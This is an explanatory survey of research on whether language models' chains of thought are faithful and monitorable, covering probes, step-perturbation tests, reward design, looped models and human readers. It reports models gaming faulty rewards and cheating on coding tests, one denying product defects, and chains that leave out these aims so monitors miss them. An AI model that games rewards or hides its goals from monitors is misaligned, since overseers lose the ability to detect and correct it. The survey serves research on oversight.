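A model may have settled on its answer before the text gives any sign of it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested for this in the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a network's activity, to predict which of four choices the model would eventually pick. At many points in each chain of reasoning, they compared the probe with two other methods. In one, they interrupted the model and forced it to answer. In the other, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the text so far and asked whether the model had reached an answer.

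Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative if the probe can predict the answer well before a reader of the text could. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Reasoning Theater*, explains that the word isn't meant to suggest deception. To measure how performative the reasoning was, the team compared how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate over the chain. A difference of zero between the two rates means that they improved together.

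| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

One MMLU question asked for the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice with over 90 percent confidence before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first leaned towards an answer based on an older version of the language, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the choices. At step 38 the model noted that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

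Remarks such as "wait" usually signaled real uncertainty. These remarks and other changes of direction made up 4.5 percent of the steps in most chains, but only 2.0 percent in chains where the probe's confidence was high throughout. However, they did not reliably occur when the probe's prediction changed.

Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident cut the text by 68 percent on MMLU and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. This is strong evidence that the model did not need most of what it wrote. It doesn't show that the omitted text could have had no effect, since a model that is confident of an answer may still change it if it finds a mistake, as in the Python question.

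An early answer can also shape the steps that follow. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small non-reasoning models. On most tasks, they could predict a model's final answer very accurately from its internal activity just before the first word of the chain. Predictions were worst for logical deduction, the task on which chains of thought helped most. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the opposite answer during writing, one model, asked about a sentence on sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that.

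The push towards the wrong answer had caused the false premise, though anyone reading that chain would think the premise had caused the answer. Such pushes rarely changed the answer in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, so reasoning models may invent premises this way less often.

### Changing a step to see if the answer follows

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. It was hard to separate the first two outcomes. Depending on the instructions to the language model that sorted them, between 4 and 89 percent of the recoveries counted as silent. The share of wrong answers was much more stable:

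| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on the sets it found harder. It gets 86.5 percent of the school maths problems right, 74.8 percent of the knowledge questions and 57.9 percent of the hard reasoning problems. Different sets need different kinds of error, so Jia and Mu also compared cases with the same kind of error. When they altered numbers, Gemma went wrong in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths and in 64.5 percent on difficult multi-step arithmetic. Among MMLU subjects, the figure ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for global facts.

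Part of this increase may have another cause. A model can go wrong in more ways on a hard problem, so a wrong answer after an altered step may not come from that step. Automatic scoring also exaggerated the rate for hard reasoning, which was 24 percent rather than 44 in a random sample that two people checked. That was still higher than the 15 percent for general knowledge and zero for school maths, so the pattern remains.

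DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the only reasoning model of the three, but its row is weaker evidence than it looks. Jia and Mu altered steps in the explanation the model writes after its long chain of thought, not in the chain itself, and its answer may already have been fixed by then.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a stricter test, in which an answer counts only if it changes to the one that the altered step implies. Their problems consist of facts about things with made-up names, so a model can't know the answers from training. Suppose the prompt includes these:

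- The keeper of Dorvin is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Pelto.
- The rival of Saffic is Tremble.

The model is asked for the rival of Dorvin's keeper. It writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and then answers "Pelto". In a second run, the first fact names Saffic as the keeper, so the model writes "Step 1: Saffic". The researchers copy the activity at the word "Saffic" into the first run, where the model wrote "Grunkum". Researchers use the same kind of swap to test whether a network follows an algorithm. If the model now answers "Tremble", the name of Saffic's rival, the activity at the written step carried the content that the next step used.

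The actual problems took two to six lookups. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the swap produced the predicted answer 76.9 percent of the time. Copying the same activity to a random place did so about 11 percent of the time, and copying it in after the model had answered never did. Editing the word in the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter.

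That conclusion may be too strong. They made the swap at one layer, and the original word stayed in the text, so the model could still read it through the layers below. When they swapped the activity representing a fact that the model needed from the prompt to solve the problem, the answer changed as predicted only 83 percent of the time. The swap misses some real dependence, so the true figure for written steps could be well above 76.9 percent.

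For Qwen3-4B, the number of lookups made almost no difference. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the swap's success rate fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six. That drop is the opposite of what Jia and Mu's results would suggest. The two experiments may involve different kinds of difficulty, since a problem can require many lookups without asking for anything the model is unlikely to know. The smaller model also solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the required format, and those 120 may not be typical. The written steps therefore tend to matter more on harder tasks, but there are exceptions.

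### Finding the sentence that mattered

Real chains of thought are much longer than these. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, with an average of 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue the chain 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed when the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning instead.

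In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model's reasoning initially headed towards 20, which is 5 × 4. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply.

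The cutting-short test does not show how important that sentence is. When the researchers stopped the model right after sentence 13 and made it answer, none of its answers were correct, because it had chosen a plan but not yet done the calculation. Across all the chains, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier work usually had more influence than those in which it calculated. Once a model has chosen a method, the calculations often follow almost automatically.

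### Why hard problems may force a model to use its steps

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and their structure gives a reason to expect that they rely partly on the text they write. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers. A result from layer 40 can't reach layer 5 unless the model writes it as a word, which then goes through all the layers from the bottom.

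Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a calculation has 200 stages, each of which takes one layer and needs the result of the stage before. The model can complete only 60 stages before it has to write something, so it must write intermediate results into the text at least three times to finish the calculation.

However, this guarantees very little text. Three intermediate results would be enough, and everything else could stay hidden. It also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, though Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

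A model may need to write its reasoning down, or it may merely tend to. The tendency could disappear, but the need lasts as long as the problem is too long for the model to solve internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more without writing than earlier Claude models could, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes such advances as already casting doubt on the future of reading models' chains of thought.

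The results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this account well, since its answers to recall questions were often ready at the start but its answers to hard science questions mostly were not. Smaller models in the same family reached their answers to the recall questions later, which would be expected if they found those questions harder. The result for GPT-OSS-120B fits less well, because its gap of 0.227 on the hard questions is far from zero.

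### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is an explanation only if somebody has verified it. They set four requirements, which we can illustrate with one of their examples, a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The long side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

- *Causal relevance*: each step must make a difference. If we replace "the long side is 13" with its denial and the model still answers 30, the step was irrelevant.
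- *Causal dependence*: the answer must come from the steps. If the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies the 32 without mentioning where it came from, the written reasoning is not the real reason for the answer.
- *Completeness*: the steps must include every important influence, though not every calculation inside the network.
- *Soundness*: the steps must be good reasoning. A model that works out the long side as 16 and then adds 13 without comment fails this.

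The first two requirements together are close to what Ought called causal responsibility. Soundness is a different kind of requirement, because a text that accurately records a model's bad reasoning still explains the resulting bad answer well. Barez and colleagues partly accept this. They say soundness is not strictly required, but they also describe all four requirements as jointly necessary.

They doubt that any single line of text can meet these requirements, because a network does many things in parallel. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, carry out a procedure and match the question to similar ones, all at once. The text will usually describe only one of these. One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59.

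They also worry that researchers trust chains of thought anyway. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and 21.7 percent of the papers treated chains of thought as a true account of what the model was doing. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, use a weaker standard. They want automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. For instance, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor can catch this even if the chain leaves out much of what happened in the network.

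The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought for monitoring, and Korbak and colleagues accept that the chains are incomplete. They differ mostly in what they want from the text. A rejected loan applicant may need to know that their postcode made no difference, which only a complete account can establish. To detect a planned theft, a monitor needs only the sentence that reveals the plan.

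Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's text reveals 40 percent of its attempts to cheat. The text would be unreliable as an explanation of any one action. But if the omissions are independent, a monitor reading it has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵). If the model leaves out the same kind of cheating every time, more attempts of that kind don't improve the monitor's chances. A chain of thought that shows no misbehavior is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, as Korbak and colleagues themselves warn.

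Researchers disagree about what to expect. Barez and colleagues trace the mismatch between a model's written steps and its computation to the design of transformers, and think it will probably persist in larger models. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most dangerous acts would take long planning, which a model would have to write down, though they leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. The experiments so far don't settle this. Nearly all use exam questions or puzzles, which give a model no reason to hide anything.

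Jia and Mu see a dilemma for monitoring. On easy tasks, the written steps don't determine the answer, so reading them reveals little. On hard tasks, the model follows a bad step to the end before a monitor can intervene. The problem on hard tasks is not very worrying if a developer can hold back the answer or action until the monitor has read the whole chain. The problem on easy tasks is more serious, because a harmful act may be an easy task.

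The weaker standard is also easier to test, because researchers can have models misbehave in a controlled setting and count how often a monitor detects it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls monitorability "a concrete alternative to faithfulness" for this kind of work. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three ways for a monitor to fail: the text may lack the necessary information, contain it in a form that is hard to understand, or state it clearly but still lead the monitor to a wrong prediction. A better monitor cannot make up for missing information.

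### Does checking a chain require understanding the network?

One objection to these tests is that we could prove a chain of thought faithful only if we already knew what the network did, in which case we would not need the chain.

The objection is wrong about causal responsibility. We can find out whether a step affects the answer without knowing how the network computes it, just as we can find out which switch controls a lamp without knowing how the house is wired. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane only had to know where a step was in the text and what answer should follow if it changed; they never worked out how Qwen3-4B looks up a fact. Jia and Mu altered the text and did not need to look inside the network.

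The tests can still take a lot of computation. Resampling each sentence of a 144-sentence chain of thought 100 times requires 14,400 continuations, which is practical for research but not for every answer a model gives. Barez and colleagues suggest training another model to recognise chains that did not produce their answers, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether it would learn anything meaningful. Users would also have to trust this second model, which would itself be opaque.

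The objection has force when the question is whether the written steps include everything that influenced the answer. A hint test can show that the steps left out one particular influence, but no number of such tests can rule out an influence that nobody thought of. Zaman and Srivastava's method goes a little further. If researchers keep the steps fixed, change the question in many ways and find that the answer never changes, they have good evidence that little of the question's influence on the answer bypasses the steps. To learn why the model wrote those steps and not others, they would still have to look inside it.

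Many users already know which influences worry them, and they can test for those without knowing anything about the network. A lender, for example, can change only the postcode on thousands of loan applications and see whether the model's decisions change. If they do, and the chains of thought never mention postcodes, then the chains are incomplete.

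## What training does to the readability of written steps

Most of the tests so far checked whether a finished model's written steps produced its answers. But developers shape those steps through training, usually by rewarding good results whether or not anyone can follow the steps. Ought predicted that end-to-end training would cause the parts of a system to drift from jobs that people can understand, and the steps in a chain of thought could drift in the same way.

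### Rewarding steps or answers in school maths

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. The DeepMind researchers used both methods to train a 70-billion-parameter language model on school maths problems. Under process supervision, the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written. Under outcome supervision, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that ended in the right number without anyone checking the steps, and repeated the cycle.

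The two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 22.3 percent with process supervision and 23.5 percent with outcome supervision. But when people read solutions with correct answers, they found faulty steps in 11.4 percent of those from the process-supervised model and 19.8 percent of those from the outcome-supervised model.

In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model, which had been rewarded for correct final answers whether or not its written steps made sense, correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

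The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the readers often disagreed. The figures are 4.8 and 7.9 percent if both readers must have seen a fault for it to count, and 18.0 and 31.7 percent if one reader is enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but with the outcomes only 77 percent. The team suspects that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the problem-solving model on this scorer's ratings instead of on right answers, faulty steps fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. In both cases, the scorer also picked the final solution. So labels for answers alone produced fairly sound steps, but only with a scorer that had, in effect, learned to check steps.

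The team points out that maths is a favourable case because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the result. For instance, an assistant rewarded for satisfying users might earn more reward by manipulating them. The readers also judged only whether the steps were correct, and a model can write correct steps without using them to reach its answer.

### Tasks that a model can learn without its steps

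Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a model used its written steps. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by rewarding only correct answers on 40 kinds of puzzle, and compared its chains of thought before and after training.

One measure, causal importance, was a version of the cutting-short test. The other, sufficiency, was whether the chain contained enough to determine the answer. To test this, the team deleted the answer from the chain and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the two answers matched, the chain counted as sufficient.

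Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On one task, rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the chains became short, vague plans.

To find out why, the team trained new copies to answer immediately, without a chain. These copies did about as well as the ones that wrote chains on the tasks where both measures had ended up low. The model could learn those tasks without written steps, so the reward did not depend on the steps being informative. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

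The problem was fairly easy to fix. For eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on explanations that a stronger model had written as if for a student. With 64 explanations, final sufficiency was about 0.65, up from less than 0.1 without them, and accuracy also improved. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the chains without lowering accuracy.

### A reward that differs from the instructions

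In those puzzles, the reward at least matched the task. Developers often can't manage that, because it is hard to write an automatic check for everything they want. In October 2026, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what a badly specified reward does to the chain of thought. They used three tasks:

| Task | Intended result | What the faulty reward paid for |
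|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit |
| Scoring two answers that people liked equally | Score them equally | Favour the answer from a Gemini model |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Pass some tests and fail at least one |

For each task, they trained one copy of a model with the correct reward and another with the faulty one. They did this with three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the prompt, a statement of the intended result and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal.

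Models trained on the faulty reward showed the behavior it was designed to encourage in at least 93 percent of cases on the writing and scoring tasks and 59 to 67 percent on coding. The correctly trained copies never did so in writing or scoring, but did in 11 to 15 percent of coding cases. The monitor flagged only 18 percent of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward.

This happened because the rewards depended only on the output, so training reinforced whatever chain came before a rewarded output. The chains had started out discussing the prompt, and mostly continued to. A model could write about staying within the word limit and then produce a text three times as long. In some coding runs, the chain shrank to a phrase such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only a little, because the chains lacked much of the information it needed.

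The monitor scored poorly even without a direct conflict between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the writing prompts, its average score was 0.19, compared with 0.21 with the limit, where 1 is perfect.

Their remedy relies on the models' tendency to discuss the prompt. If the prompt described the real reward, the chain would probably mention it. The developer doesn't know what is wrong with the reward but has the outputs from the first training run and their scores. A language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer adds each one to the prompts of an untrained model and keeps the one that raises the model's reward the most. One such description was that high scores went to responses over the word limit.

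Training then started again with the description in half of the prompts. The updates treated the model's text as if it had been written without the description, so the model learned to state the goal without being told it. Its written reasoning on one coding task now included, "We need to produce buggy solution." The monitor's detection rate rose from 18 to 85 percent.

On average, the share of outputs that exploited the reward fell only from 87 to 79 percent. The method makes a bad goal visible, but a person still has to correct the reward. The method also caused false alarms. In the scoring task, correctly trained models now wrote that the two answers should get nearly equal scores regardless of quality. This was the intended result, but the monitor flagged it as suspicious.

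Yan and Hewitt also gave the chains to untrained models and had them write the output. On coding, the new chains led to 28 percentage points more exploitation than the old ones. On the writing task, the two kinds of chain had almost the same effect, even though the goal appeared only in the new ones. In Ought's terms, the old chains were causally responsible for overlong answers but incomplete, because they left out the aim of length.

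### Rewarding chains that predict the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, also from October 2026, proposes rewarding the chain itself for being informative. The model writes several chains for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The method then checks how much more likely each output is after its own chain than after the group of chains on average:

reward = log [ P(output after its own chain) ÷ average P(output after each chain) ] ÷ length of output

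Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single word. The word has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the word had a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward would be log 1, which is zero. The word's own chain might still be long and sensible, but a reader would learn nothing about the output from it that they couldn't learn from the prompt.

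This reward uses no monitor or labels for bad behaviour, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular checker. The most informative quarter of the chains all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. Another term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without it, the model could raise its reward by giving words a private meaning.

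The team first tried this on three models whose chains had become less informative through earlier training. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained with a reward for brevity. A language model rated its chains for coverage and clarity, and the average rating on difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56 percent of that loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length.

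The other two models had become harder to monitor in ways that mattered more:

| Model | Bad outputs before | Bad outputs after | Share caught before | Share caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that cheats on tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer-support model that denies product defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Unlike Yan and Hewitt's method, this one changed the models' behaviour a great deal. The share of coding outputs that really worked rose from 11.2 to 48.6 percent. The team swapped chains between the old and new coding models and found that most of this gain came from the new model writing different chains. The old model could already write correct code when given a suitable chain, but it rarely wrote such a chain itself.

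Longer chains don't explain the coding result. When the team rewarded length until the chains were equally long, the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating. The model also wasn't just copying its output into the chain, since deleting such copies hardly affected the monitor's success.

The evidence is mixed on whether the chains also had more effect on the outcome after the new training. In the coding and customer-support models, cutting the chain short changed the outcome more than it had before. On the science questions, the team measured the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability of the answer. That share rose from 37.4 to 41.9 percent for the shortened chains and from 41.9 to 45.5 percent for the original model. Each figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, so there may have been no real change.

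### Does training for results erode legibility?

A reward for results can affect the written steps, but it doesn't do so consistently. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, the chains got worse on a little under half of the tasks. The reward indirectly supports good steps when the model needs them to get the result, but they can drift when it doesn't. Ought's prediction therefore fits better when the model doesn't need the steps. Drift is most worrying when the reward differs from what people want, since that is when they most need to read the steps. Yan and Hewitt's rewards were extreme, however, and a subtler flaw might be more or less visible in the steps.

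These experiments also suggest that models can write readable steps without losing much accuracy. But the models were small or medium-sized, and most of the training runs lasted a few hundred updates. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether its gains would persist after further training, which matters because developers keep training models for new skills.

### Making the chain the only route to the answer

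A different approach is to block the direct route from question to answer. Ideally, the question would determine the chain and the chain alone would determine the answer:

P(answer | question, chain) = P(answer | chain)

The simplest way to get this is to train a model to answer from its chain alone. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why that can fail. The training data contain one right answer to each question, but many chains could lead to it, and the easiest to learn is one that just states the answer. If the chain reads "The answer is B" and the model then answers B, the equation holds. Changing the B to a C would also change the model's answer, so the chain would pass a test of causal responsibility. But a reader couldn't learn from it why B is right, because the model did all the reasoning before it wrote the first word.

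CASE instead starts with ordinary worked examples and adds three altered versions of each. If the question is which gas plants take in to make sugar, the set might look like this:

| Question | Gas that the chain argues for | Answer the model must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide |
| Original | Oxygen | Oxygen |
| With a hint that it is oxygen | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide |
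| Removed | Carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide |

In every row, the right response is to follow the chain. The model learns to write chains only from the first row, so it doesn't learn to argue for oxygen. After training, CASE also stops the attention layers from carrying information directly from the words of the question to the answer, but the answer choices stay visible.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On easy school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B originally changed only 4.2 percent of its answers when they replaced its chain with dots. With CASE, it changed 63.6 percent. When they kept the chain but substituted a different question, CASE reduced the share of changed answers from 35.8 to 0.2 percent. Accuracy rose slightly, from 92.2 to 94.4 percent.

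Most of this came from the block on attention, which alone raised the result of the dots test to 61.0 percent, while training alone raised it only to 7.8 percent. This makes the result less impressive, because a model that can see only four choices and a row of dots has to guess, and a random guess would differ from its earlier answer about 75 percent of the time. The test confirms that the block works, but not that the chains explain the answers well.

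The block is also incomplete. For true-or-false questions, the model still needs to see the statement it is judging. On one such set, substituting a different question changed more answers with CASE than without it for two of the three models. The model also writes its chain with the question in view, so its internal activity at each word of the chain can hold information about the question that the word itself doesn't show, and the answer can still draw on that activity. Deleting the question and rereading the chain as plain text would prevent this, but it gave worse results.

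### Reasoning in internal states

All these methods assume that the model writes its reasoning down. A looped language model has less need to, because it passes the output of its last layer back to its first and runs the same layers again before it writes anything. The 60-layer model in the previous section had to write down intermediate results to complete a 200-stage calculation. If it ran its layers four times, it would have room for 240 stages and might not need to write any down.

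*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped language models that usually run their layers four times. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Looping helped small test models combine facts, for instance to find the teacher of someone's instructor, but it did not help them store more facts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) makes the approach simpler to use by replacing the three main phases of Ouro's initial training with one.

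Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's internal steps are more faithful than a chain of thought, because the internal states produce the answer, whereas a chain may be a justification added after the decision was made. Training also teaches the model to predict the next word after each loop, so researchers can stop at any loop and read a provisional answer.

The evidence comes from a test in which Ouro judged whether pairs of questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Its answer after the second loop matched its answer after the fourth for only 361 of 1,000 pairs, so the later loops clearly affected the answer. By contrast, a probe could predict the answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, almost perfectly before the model had written its reasoning.

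That does not meet Zhu and colleagues' own standard, which is that changing an intermediate state should change the answer accordingly. They say they could not manipulate the internal reasoning, so they only observed whether the answers changed from loop to loop. Swapping activity between two inputs would test this more directly. Even if the states are faithful, this method lets a person read very little of them. For a pair of Quora questions, the record might be "no, yes, yes, yes", with no indication of why the answer changed.

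In ordinary text, the later loops seem to change much less. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models, including four versions of Ouro. In six of the eight, the first loop settled 76 to 89 percent of the words the model wrote, and this share hardly changed on harder maths problems. The two findings are compatible, since most words in a text are easy to predict and the Quora pairs were often ambiguous. But they suggest that the extra loops are not usually a sequence of new thoughts.

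Researchers can sometimes read more from models that use a different form of internal reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two designs, Coconut and CODI, which feed the model's last internal state back in where the next word would normally go. After several such steps, the model writes its answer. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves three crosswords and eight sudokus. The researchers translated each internal state into the words it most resembled. The top results included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

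When the models answered arithmetic problems correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the expected steps in 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. The test was generous, because they knew which numbers to look for and accepted any of the ten closest words at each step. Without knowing the expected steps, they could still recover and check a chain of steps for most of the correct answers, but for only a minority of the wrong ones, which are the answers people most need explained. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with or without internal steps.

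These models were very small, and their training may be why their steps were readable. Coconut first learned to write its steps in words, and its developers then replaced the written steps one at a time with internal ones. CODI learned to match the internal activity of a version that wrote its steps out. Huginn, a looped model, did not learn to reason by replacing written steps, and *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites researchers who looked for intermediate values in it and found none. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), looped models reached correct answers even though many of the intended intermediate results were barely detectable.

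## Whether people understand steps they can read

Even if a model's written steps were legible, complete and caused its answer, a person could read and agree with every step and still misunderstand how they led to the answer. Ought's judges of film reviews were in roughly that position by design, because each saw only one step. But even readers who see the whole text can misjudge which parts mattered.

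### Guessing which sentence mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested 80 university graduates. They read chains of thought from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school maths problems that the models always solved. Each of the 50 questions showed a chain up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the one whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. As a hint, they saw how the different sentence would begin.

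To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off randomness in the model's word choice so that only the deletion could make a difference. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between. Each question offered one sentence whose deletion changed the target and three whose deletion did not.

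The participants averaged 29 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, and their scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. Taking longer over a question didn't help, and neither did a technical degree or frequent use of AI. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right on only 40 percent of those questions.

In one item, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total, which is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. The chain of thought went like this:

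| Option | What the model wrote, in outline |
|---|---|
| A | James is doing sprints |
| B | The problem says 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 m each |
| – | I need the weekly total |
| C | Let me break this down step by step |
| D | First, let's understand the components |
| – | There are 3 sprints per session and 3 sessions per week |
| Target | Each sprint is 60 metres |

The right answer is C. Without it, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", so it had stopped listing facts and started planning a calculation. B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions 60 metres, but deleting it made no real difference, probably because the model could still read the 60 in the problem itself.

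Someone who chooses B has understood the arithmetic and misjudged only what the model would write next. Leaving out C would probably not have changed the answer of 540 either, since these problems are easy for the model. Levy and colleagues did not test that, because they regenerated only the target sentence. Their experiment therefore shows that people are bad at telling which sentences influence what the model writes next, but it provides little evidence about whether people can tell which ones produce the answer.

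Deleting a sentence also fails to reveal its effect when another sentence can take its place. In another item, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose an earlier sentence that gave the "four times". This was wrong because the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so the earlier mention was no longer needed. The right choice was the sentence that gave Seattle's 20. The 20 was also in the original problem, as the 60 metres had been for James, but this time deleting it from the chain did matter. No simple rule about repeated facts would have given the right answer to both items.

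Some of the measured influences may be accidents. If two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can switch the model from one to the other, and a method that always takes the most likely word will count this as a complete change. Resampling many times would show how often this happens. Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's chains but only 20.9 percent on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. They may have consistently followed a wrong rule, such as choosing the sentence most similar in content to the target.

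### Two remarks that look alike

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer instead. They had a model continue its chain of thought 50 times from each step, and defined:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

While solving a geometry problem, a reasoning model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first remark was about how it had set up the problem, and it did not change the probability of the model's eventual answer, which was correct. The second was about the coordinates of point A, where the model then found a sign error. This remark raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent, so its importance was 0.42. A reader who saw only the two remarks would have no reason to rank one above the other.

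This measure can also give a step zero importance when the answer logically depends on it. If a model would work out 3 × 3 on every attempt, for example, writing it down doesn't change the odds. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to find the steps that determined whether the model reached an answer. Such steps are rare. In the chains they used for their main test, from a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, fewer than 2 steps in 100 clearly shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

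The team then asked four language models, including the one that had written the chains, to pick out these steps by reading the text. The larger judges did better than chance, but on a standard score for finding rare items, the best got only about a ninth of what was achievable. (Even a perfect judge would not get full marks, because the measured importance is itself an estimate from a limited number of continuations.)

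Training the judges on measured examples helped a lot, but mainly with chains that ended in a wrong answer. Suppose a trained judge reads 1,000 steps, of which about 18 are important, and flags the five it rates highest. About three of the five will be important if the steps come from chains with wrong answers, but on average less than one will be if they come from chains with right answers.

Part of the reason may be that the important step in a failed chain is often the one where the model states its final answer, which is easy to spot without understanding the reasoning. In a successful chain, the important steps are usually the ones where the model discovers how to solve the problem. Readers would most like to find these steps, but little in the text distinguishes them from the others.

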